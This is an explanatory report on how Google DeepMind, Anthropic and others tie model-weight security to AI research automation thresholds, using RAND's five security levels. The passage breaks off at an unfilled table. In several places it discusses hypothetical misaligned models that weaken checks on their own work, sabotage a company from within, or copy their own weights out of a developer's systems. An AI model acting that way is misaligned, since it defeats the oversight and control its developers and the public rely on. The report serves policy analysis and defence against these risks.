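# Weight security requirements tied to AI research automation in developers' safety frameworks

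## Model weights, automated AI research and RAND's five security levels

In safety frameworks, AI developers set out what they will do if their models become capable of serious harm. The frameworks also address how well a company should guard the files that hold a trained model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the companies that build the most capable models, each link that protection in particular to a model's ability to do AI research. A model that can speed up or automate AI research could help its holder build stronger models. A thief who copied it would get the same help, though how much that would be worth is disputed.

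The three frameworks differ in how much protection they call for, when it must be in place, and how firmly the company commits itself. The usual scale for comparing them is the five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors for RAND, a US non-profit research organisation.

### What weights are and what a copy gives its holder

A large AI model consists of a mathematical design, called its architecture, and a very large set of numbers, called its weights, that determine what the design does with an input. During training, a computer runs the model on huge amounts of data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the outputs. The finished weights of a leading model can take up terabytes of storage.

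The weights file contains most of what the developer paid for. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models when the report came out. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who has the file doesn't have to gather the data, computing power and methods to train a model from scratch. They still need hardware to run it and knowledge of the architecture, which is hard to keep secret and which a thief might infer from the weights themselves.

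Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems, whether by an outsider, an employee or the model itself. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice. No one can recall the copy, because it is on machines the developer does not control and the holder can duplicate it or pass it on. By contrast, when someone misuses a model over the internet, the developer can close the account, change a filter or withdraw the service. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

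A stolen copy of a model may also lose its safeguards. The developer applies some of these on its own systems, by filtering requests and answers, having staff look for abuse, and restricting who may have an account, so they don't protect a copy that runs elsewhere. Others are behaviors trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a weapon. These depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior, so anyone who has the weights can train the model further on examples of compliance until the refusals fade. This further training, known as fine-tuning, takes far less computing power than the original run.

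Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this reason for guarding weights, saying that their release or unauthorised modification "may enable the removal of any safeguards". Google reports no test of this, but the mechanism is easy to understand, since whoever holds the weights has the same power over them as the developer.

Weights are also easier to secure than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources, but weights are terabytes of numbers that have to be moved over a network or on a disk. Few tasks require reading the whole file, so most staff can work with a model through software that doesn't give them a copy of the weights. A large complication is that customers expect the model to be online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate it from outside networks.

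### Two routes from automated research to harm

A model that does AI research can be dangerous even if it is used only inside the company that developed it. The company may use it to design and train the next model, and that one to build another, faster than human reviewers can follow. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could also weaken the checks on its own work. Google therefore asks for a review before "high-risk internal deployments" as well as before public release. The safeguards it lists for these cases include monitoring, limits on what the model can do, and further training to correct its behaviour.

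The other danger is theft, which would let someone else run the model outside the developer's controls. Google warns that a thief could use a highly capable model to gain other dangerous capabilities, or could run it without adequate oversight. The remedy is ordinary security, such as access controls, guarded buildings and vetted staff.

Weight theft and reckless use by the developer itself require different safeguards. The two risks overlap in one case, because a misaligned model might try to copy its own weights to an outside machine. Google notes that measures against theft also help against this, and that it uses RAND's scale here for lack of a better reference, although RAND did not design the scale for models that try to copy themselves.

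### If a threshold, then a safeguard

Safety frameworks consist mostly of conditional promises. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, describes the protection such a model would need, and tests its models as it builds them. If a model reaches that capability, or comes close, the developer has promised to put the protection in place.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how these policies became normal practice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, and eleven contain measures to secure weights. The dangers that come up most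 often are automated AI research, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Nine of the policies also set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development, if the safeguards are not ready. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, describe its thresholds and comply with it.

Anthropic and Google use the term AI "R&D", while OpenAI uses "self-improvement", and the three companies set their thresholds at different points. Below, "AI research threshold" means any capability level that a framework defines by how far a model speeds up or automates AI research.

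Conditional commitments are attractive because strong security is expensive and slows people down, and a company can put it off until it has a model that warrants it. But these commitments depend on tests that detect the capability in time and on a clear definition of the safeguard. A promise of "strong security" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which attackers it must protect against. In 2024 RAND observed that developers' frameworks had not yet defined concrete plans for security, and it offered its levels partly to fill that gap.

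### How RAND built the scale

Nevo and his co-authors drew on published literature and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight in information security. The others included government national security personnel, security specialists from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

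In the first of four steps, the team sorted attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. It then listed 38 distinct ways to gain access to model weights, in nine groups that range from software flaws to bribery and physical break-ins. Most of the 38 have been used in real attacks.

Next, the experts rated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each point covers 20 percentage points, so a 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent and a 5 means a chance above 80 percent. The hypothetical target was an average technology company with only common protections, and "success" meant real progress towards obtaining the weights, even if the attacker did not steal them.

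The team then assigned each defence against an attack method to the lowest security level whose matching attacker class scored above 1 for that method. Bribing an employee, for example, scored 1 for the two weakest classes and 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at the third level. The team later adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, since some needs, such as several layers of defence in case one fails, do not follow from any single attack method.

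These scores summarise expert opinion rather than measurements. RAND describes each as a "center of mass" of views, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. They agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. The scores may also be too low. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states, so a record of known cases understates what such states can do. Each score also covers only one attempt, and a method with a 20 percent chance of success would have about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

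### The attackers and the levels

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is defined by the attacker class with the same number. The resources in the table are approximate upper bounds for one operation, and the last column gives a small selection from much longer lists.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of one operation | Kinds of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
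| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers only, managed encryption keys, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Fewer people with access, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
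| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

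The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Budget is also a poor measure of the top classes, because a state that has spent decades building its tools can reuse them at little extra cost, and it has powers that no criminal can buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations every year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations to which such a state gives the highest priority.

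The third class includes both a well-funded criminal gang with no access to the company and a disgruntled researcher with plenty of access but hardly any budget. RAND grouped them because stopping either takes a similar level of investment, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. As a result, an SL2 requirement in a safety framework does not cover insiders at all, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

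Each level includes the measures of those below it. SL1 and SL2 consist of ordinary security done thoroughly. At SL3, a company has to assume that the attacker is already inside or knows the system better than the people who built it, so it reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights.

At SL4, developers protect critical points with hardware instead of relying on software alone. One measure is confidential computing, in which the processor shields data even while working on it. Another is a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. At 10 kilobytes a second, written answers can still get through, but a one-terabyte file would take more than three years to transfer. At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the company needs them to serve users. Security takes priority over keeping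 the service running, even when something has broken.

Such measures make work harder for the people who use the models, so RAND's experts disagreed about them. Some maintained that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others thought so small a number unnecessary or unworkable. The report describes heated debate over the cap on outgoing data, which some experts called an extremely useful tool that would barely affect legitimate use and others called ineffective and harmful. Both disagreements matter a great deal to a company whose researchers experiment on its best models every day. RAND intends its measures to apply to unreleased models, during training, research and internal use, as well as to publicly available ones.

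The definition of SL5 is also more cautious than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attacker, or most of that attacker's operations in the case of SL2 and SL4. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, so even the highest level offers no guarantee. People disagree about whether a company can reach SL4 or SL5 and still run a business.

### Goals and benchmarks

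"SL3" can mean the goal, a system that would probably stop a crime syndicate or a hostile employee. It can also mean the benchmark, RAND's list of the measures it estimates to be the minimum for meeting that goal.

A company might protect its weights just as well without matching RAND's list, or adopt every item and still lose the weights through a forgotten second copy on a poorly guarded server. RAND warns that extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, because each kind of attack may offer a separate path to the weights. It also states that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They are meant to inform a security team's judgement, and RAND expected to have to correct them over time.

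Google quotes that warning, and the security levels in its framework refer to RAND's goals and principles, not to the concrete measures. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, Google bases its recommended level on who would want the model and what they could do to get it. It argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with such a weapon have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be capable of an OC3 theft. It therefore stops short of SL3 and recommends SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

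Choosing the goal over the benchmark is defensible, since attackers change and lists go out of date, but it makes a commitment harder to check from outside. An auditor can establish whether a company has an insider-threat programme, but whether its defences would "likely thwart" a foreign intelligence service is a matter of judgement, and experts disagree. RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that the SL3 list would suffice against every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. AI research thresholds involve SL4 and SL5 because states are among the likeliest thieves of a model that could automate AI research.

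RAND's scale describes what it would take to protect model weights against a given attacker, but RAND states that the scale does not determine which models need which level. According to RAND, that choice depends on what the model can do, what that means for national security and competition, and whether similar capabilities are already available elsewhere. In practice, companies make the choice in their safety frameworks.

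### RAND's later work

The 2024 levels remain in use. RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgements, correct formatting and extend an appendix. Two 2026 publications build on the report.

In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues) extended the method to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It kept the attacker classes and the five levels unchanged but renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a parallel set for insights, ISL1 to ISL5. Most other writers, including Google in its April 2026 framework, use "SL" for weights.

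The old scale covers only weights, so a framework that sets a level on it does not commit the developer to protecting the research methods behind those weights. Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, with no further research, whereas an insight can improve every model its holder later trains, provided the holder has the computing power and engineers to use it. Insights are also much harder to contain, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some are short enough to slip out in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company may sensibly aim for different levels on the two scales, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

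In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for SL5 facilities that run finished models and concluded that builders could start now with proven technology. The 2024 report had called SL5 "currently not possible". The facilities would have limited connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

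The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI companies, published a first draft of detailed requirements for the top level in March 2026. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), names an AI laboratory close to fully automated research as a primary use case. It also counts a model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against spies to cover much of that danger.

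## Google DeepMind's recommended security level for each threshold

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, recommends a security level on RAND's scale for each capability that could lead to severe harm. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and SL4 for a model that can do the work of Google's own AI researchers. It recommends lower levels for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. These levels are advice to the whole field, however, and Google has several ways under its own rules to accept a model that does not meet them.

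Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model that reaches a CCL poses a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes measures to reduce it. To define a CCL, Google DeepMind works out how a model could plausibly lead to severe harm and then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need.

### The case for matching security to severity

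A company that guarded every model at SL4 would slow its researchers even when they worked on models that a foreign intelligence service has little reason to steal. If it guarded every model at SL2, it would leave the most dangerous ones exposed to theft by criminal gangs and states.

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced the framework's second version, defends tiered security as a balance between reducing risk and "fostering access and innovation". Assigning a level to each CCL also shows where the strongest protection is needed. Google DeepMind gave AI research the highest level because, if models that can accelerate or automate it spread uncontrolled, society could find the pace of AI development very hard to manage.

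There is also a good argument for publishing the levels. Outsiders can see which attackers Google has in mind, and security engineers get a target years before they need to meet it. The early target matters because, as Google DeepMind points out, this kind of security takes time to build.

The framework also briefly explains why it recommends each level and not a higher one. Google DeepMind includes harm to innovation among its reasons for not going higher. Critics can then dispute a specific premise, such as how much a thief could do with the weights alone, instead of arguing about whether SL3 sounds strict enough.

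### How the thresholds changed

Google DeepMind has published four editions of the framework. Each has a lower threshold for models that speed up AI research and a higher one for models that can take it over.

| Edition | Lower AI research threshold | Higher AI research threshold | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | Could significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could automate the whole AI research pipeline at a fraction of the cost of human labour | None assigned |
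| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | Can speed up AI development, or has done so, to well above the 2020–2024 rate, for example to double | Can automate the whole pipeline at a competitive cost | SL3 for the lower, SL4 for the higher |
| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Has sped up AI development to substantially above historical rates | Can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a comparable total cost | SL3 for the lower, SL4 for the higher |
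| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* described security measures in some detail but left matching them to models' capabilities to later work. It ranked the measures on its own scale from 0 to 4 and gave rough equivalents on an early version of RAND's scale. At level 2, nobody outside the core research team could access the raw weights alone without a business reason. At level 3, staff could access them only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations. At level 4, roughly equal to RAND's top level, people generally could not access the weights at all, even with a colleague's approval, and the model ran on separate hardware that kept data encrypted during use.

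Version 2.0 answered that question and replaced the company's own scale with RAND's. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended SL2 for its biological, chemical and cyber thresholds, SL3 for the lower AI research threshold and SL4 for the higher one. Version 2.0 was clearer about how much protection each capability needed, but much less specific about how to provide it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) kept both security levels but rewrote the thresholds and renamed them "acceleration" and "automation". The new wording for acceleration is harder to test, although *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described the revised CCL definitions as sharper. Version 1.0 gave a threefold speed-up as an example and version 2.0 a twofold one, while version 3.0 gives no number and does not specify which years count as "historical".

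The old acceleration threshold covered any model that could speed up AI development, even if nobody had yet used it that way. Since version 3.0, it has covered only models that have already done so. This bases the threshold on evidence from real work instead of a forecast, but it is less suited to security, because thieves can use a new model as soon as they have copied it. For earlier warning, Google relies on alert thresholds set slightly below each CCL.

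The automation threshold became easier to reach in one respect. Version 1.0 required a model to be far cheaper than human labour, but a model now counts if the total cost is about the same. The effect of the phrase "any team" is less clear. It most naturally means whichever team one picks, which would be nearly as demanding as the old wording about the whole pipeline. But it could also mean at least one team, and a model might reach that threshold much sooner.

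Google DeepMind also reclassified the risk from automated AI research. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of its framework treated it as a form of misuse, in which the wrong people obtain a model and use it to build more powerful ones. Version 3.0 made it a separate category. As Flynn and colleagues explain, a model this capable might also act in ways nobody directed, and a company would probably use it in its own development process. Google DeepMind therefore extended its reviews to large internal deployments, but did not change the security levels.

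In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached the warning stage before the right protections were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or add further protocols, such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, it wrote that a response plan "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention a hold and rely instead on a formal decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

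Version 3.1 is the current edition. Google DeepMind lists nothing newer on its frontier safety page, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found the same in late September. Version 3.1 left the wording and levels of the AI research thresholds unchanged. It mainly strengthened security for the misuse thresholds and added a class of lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One of these covers models with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google could not rule out their undermining human control. That threshold has no named security level, and Google only has to judge that the security is adequate.

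### SL3 for acceleration and SL4 for automation

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for a model that reaches "ML [machine learning] R&D acceleration level 1". A model reaches this level when people have used it to speed up AI development and, as a result, AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Google DeepMind recommends strong security because someone with unrestricted access to the model could move much faster towards more powerful models and other dangerous capabilities. A theft could therefore have lasting effects on society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and to govern it. But Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It concludes that the weights matter less by themselves, and treats this as a reason against security levels that would greatly hamper innovation.

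A laboratory might double its rate of progress by using one model to propose experiments and write the code, other software to run the experiments on thousands of chips, and another model to check the results, while researchers decide what to pursue. A thief who copied the first model's weights would have an important component, but would still have to build or steal the rest of the system to approach the same speed.

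The argument is a plausible prediction, but Google DeepMind offers no measurements to support it. Its strength depends on how hard the rest of the system is to reproduce. A large company or a state might assemble its own version fairly quickly, and the code that connects the parts is easier to steal than the weights because it is far smaller.

The choice of SL3 depends heavily on this prediction. Google DeepMind noted in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that most of the threat models behind these thresholds involve well-resourced attackers, but RAND did not design SL3 to stop intelligence agencies. If the weights turn out to be worth more than the company expects, SL3 will not reliably keep them from a state that wants them.

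According to the same report, Google DeepMind set two thresholds because it identified two capabilities, acceleration and automation, through which a model could contribute to dangers such as AI progress becoming too fast for human oversight and governance to keep up. It expects the two capabilities to arrive together, but either might raise some of the risks without the other. The report describes the underlying threat models as abstract, uncertain and novel.

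A model reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" devoted to improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for this level, even though such exceptional security might hinder innovation, and stresses that the whole field must adopt it. With enough computing power, someone with unrestricted access to a model at this level could quickly reach capabilities far beyond those in the other CCLs. Google DeepMind also considers the possibility that AI systems themselves would have that access. The result could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence against rapidly improving, possibly superhuman AI in hostile hands.

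Google DeepMind leaves the point about workflows out of this second argument and doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a model able to replace a whole research team could also rebuild the tools and procedures around it, so a thief would need little besides computing power.

The framework gives only a few examples of what each level might involve. For SL3, these include preventing anyone from accessing the weights alone, hardening the infrastructure and blocking the transfer of data out of Google's systems. For SL4, Google might also isolate the weights, strengthen data centre security and reduce the number of places an attacker could target.

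### Level 2+ for misuse

Google DeepMind added a level, "Security Level 2+", between RAND's SL2 and SL3. It consists of SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Version 3.1 recommends it for all three misuse CCLs: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Version 3.0 recommended SL2 for all three.

The additions might include a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and a search of training data for signs of tampering. Google might also process untrusted inputs in a sealed-off environment, hire testers to imitate well-resourced attackers, and have specialists look for intruders and respond to incidents around the clock.

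Google DeepMind accepts that states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but it recommends only security level 2+ because defenders could use automation too and society could adapt after a theft. For manipulation, its reasons are that the harm would unfold more slowly and that social defences might work. It cites no such remedy for automated AI research, where it fears that capabilities would grow too quickly for anyone to respond.

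The reasons given for the misuse security levels barely changed when Google DeepMind raised those levels. The prospect of better cyber-defence was used to support SL2 in version 3.0 and is used to support 2+ in version 3.1. The framework's change log attributes the increase to the threat from insiders and non-state attackers, but both already existed in 2025. The reasons therefore help explain why Google DeepMind does not recommend very high security, but they do not determine exactly which level it should recommend.

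Level 2+ is also closer to SL3 than its name makes it sound. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, who make up most of the attackers that SL3 should stop. RAND's test for SL3 is that a system would probably defeat these attackers, and Google DeepMind does not claim this for 2+. Its SL3 examples also include a rule against access by one person alone, which is not in its list for 2+.

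An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new level an improvement but found the new governance section thin. It also criticised the framework for relying on Google's internal judgement with little external accountability.

### What a recommended level commits Google to

Google DeepMind describes each recommended level as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI" should apply to a model at that CCL, and says its own security may often exceed it. The framework does not state which RAND level Google's weights meet now, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much work reaching SL3 or SL4 would require.

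Because the levels follow RAND's goals, Google can choose its own methods. It may wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing them, so that it can consider the threats at that time. Google may also lower a recommendation if its understanding of the risk changes. It says this might happen, for example, if other public models already have much the same capabilities with weaker security, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

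### How Google decides whether a risk is acceptable

Version 3.1 sets out the decision in five stages:

1. Google identifies risks that could be significant or severe and develops scenarios for how they might occur.
2. It tests what the model could do without safeguards, and compares the results with the thresholds. It does this before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and again for a later version if there has been a material increase in capability. A small release to trusted testers may not need the full assessment.
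3. If the model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which usually includes security measures and safeguards on the model's use.
4. It assesses the risk that remains. This includes trying to break into its own security infrastructure. For a model at a CCL, staff also write a safety case, a structured argument that the severe risks are now acceptably low.
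5. An internal governance body decides whether to accept that remaining risk.

In the second stage, Google can use its own progress in AI research as evidence, alongside formal tests, because it doesn't expect any other group to work significantly harder at AI research than it does. For other dangers, such as weapons or cyberattacks, the tests have to be cautious because determined outsiders might put more effort into drawing dangerous abilities out of a model than Google's testers do.

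At the fifth stage, Google considers the risk acceptable if the model has reached no thresholds. If the model has reached an AI research CCL, Google must satisfy two conditions.

One condition is that safeguards on how people use the model must reduce the remaining risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. This condition applies to Google's public release of the model and to high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research, but not to further development.

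The other condition concerns the security of the weights, and it has no exception for further development. Google can satisfy it in any of these ways:

- It has brought security up to the recommended level, SL3 or SL4.
- It judges that the existing security is adequate for some other reason, for example because it matches or exceeds the protection of models with similar capabilities or risks.
- It judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

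Suppose a future Gemini model can automate the work of Google's research teams. If Google protects it at SL3 and a competitor protects an equally capable model at SL2, Google would fall short of its own SL4 recommendation but could still judge the model acceptable because its security exceeds the competitor's.

There is a sensible reason for allowing this. If a thief can get the same capability more easily from another company, extra security at Google prevents little harm and still slows its researchers. But the framework does not specify whether Google should compare its security with that of the best-protected similar model, the worst-protected one or something in between. This comparison is also only one example of how Google might find its security adequate, so it could rely on other grounds. SL4 is therefore a clear public target, but Google has not promised to reach it before it continues.

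Version 3.1 is slightly firmer on this point than version 3.0, which introduced the same alternatives with "if, for example" and so implied that Google could accept a model for reasons not on the list. Google DeepMind removed those words in version 3.1, but it still allows for "some level of subjective analysis" and still considers whether a measure is proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

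Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework is also less clear about who makes the decision. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, including the company's AGI Safety Council, while version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Google may involve outside experts if it thinks they are needed, but it does not need their approval. If a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with governments.

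### What Google has found in its Gemini models

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, against the thresholds in version 2.0 of its safety framework, then called "uplift" and "autonomy". The company concluded that the model had crossed neither, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT. The autonomy assessment used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

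Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some parts of the work were becoming automated, but with people still involved.

The finding on acceleration matters because a model can make individual tasks much faster without speeding up the whole process. If a model writes code in minutes but the experiment ties up scarce chips for two weeks, overall progress may hardly change. Version 3.1 defines acceleration by the pace of AI progress, so faster coding alone would not cross the threshold. The other threshold requires a model that can completely take over a team's work, so partial automation does not meet it. Based on these findings, the framework would not recommend SL3 or SL4 for Gemini 4 Argon under either AI research threshold.

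Google is well placed to know whether its research has sped up, but outsiders would find it hard to check this conclusion because much of the evidence is in internal records and version 3.1 gives no figure for a "substantial" acceleration. The Gemini 4 Argon report has a section on independent external testing for each of the three misuse categories, but not for AI research.

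## Anthropic's move from a required standard to an industry recommendation

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a firmer rule than Google's. If a model crossed an AI research threshold, the company had to meet a named security standard before deploying the model or continuing to store it. Anthropic has since replaced that rule with a list of its own plans, which for weight security consist mainly of research projects and closer monitoring, and a list of what it thinks every leading developer should do. The second list includes security at roughly SL4, but Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't.

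In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold. Under the new policy, meeting the threshold did not by itself require the company to raise its weight security to any particular level.

### The rule from 2024 to early 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's levels. Each ASL covers both weight security and safeguards on how people use the model. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

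Version 2.0, effective from October 2024, introduced a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. Version 2.1 split it in two in March 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) summarises both parts in its change log:

- AI R&D-4 was "the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work". It required the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic also had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.
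- AI R&D-5 was "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods. This threshold required at least an ASL-4 Security Standard, intended to stop theft by states, which Anthropic had yet to write.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to "deploy or store" a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 sufficed, or if Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. Including storage was important because a thief can steal an unreleased model.

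Anthropic designed the ASL-3 Security Standard to resist most attackers who try to steal model weights. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the standard covers criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees, and states that use broad, untargeted methods. Most of these attackers belong to OC3 or below on RAND's scale. The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or the few non-state groups with similar resources and skills.

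Anthropic (2026) also lists the measures it planned for this standard in October 2024, though it called the list non-binding. More than one person would have to authorise access to the weights, and that access would be temporary. Researchers would work through tools that did not expose the weights directly. The security team would plant fake weights to catch intruders and sweep the company's premises for surveillance equipment.

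### The exclusion of sophisticated insiders

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees who work for a foreign government or act under its pressure. Version 2.2 changed a footnote to exclude any insider who was sophisticated or state-compromised, even if not both.

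Anthropic gave different reasons for weapons and for AI research. For weapons, it feared that many people would use a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past those safeguards, was a more likely cause than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they did not affect the risk much. For AI R&D-4, it argued that the danger came from AI systems sabotaging the company from within and generally did not depend on theft.

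The small number of capable employees is a weak reason by itself, since one theft is enough. The argument about AI research is better, but it assumes a thief would gain little from a model that can do a junior researcher's work. Google DeepMind takes theft more seriously and recommends SL3 at its own lower threshold.

The footnote also widened the gap between Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders, by removing sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 had to stop.

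### The new threshold

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic has revised it four times since, most recently in version 3.4 on 8 July. A single threshold, "Automated R&D in key domains", has replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. It covers AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

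For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which suits current models' strengths and is easier to assess. In version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if either of these is true:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

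The second test has further conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing much to the research. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, it must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

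Doubling the rate of progress is demanding because gains multiply from year to year. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together increase effective scale 9-fold (3 × 3). Two normal years give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means achieving an 81-fold increase in one year. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, an improvement that normally takes three years.

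Anthropic also distinguishes faster progress from higher researcher productivity, because more productive researchers may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in version 3.1.

Version 3.4 also clarified that Anthropic would not consider the threshold met if AI tools only kept progress at its usual pace, even if progress would have slowed sharply without them, because the trend might continue. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, and admits that it has had difficulty defining this.

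That choice makes sense for a warning about runaway progress, but it suits weight security less well. A shortage of chips could keep Anthropic below the threshold even if a thief with plenty of chips could use the same model to do a great deal of research.

Anthropic has not replaced the old threshold for entry-level work. It accepts that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible, but it has not added any.

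### The company's plan and its advice to the industry

For each threshold, Anthropic now lists its own plan beside its recommendation for the industry. The table shows the main entries for automated research.

| Risk | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
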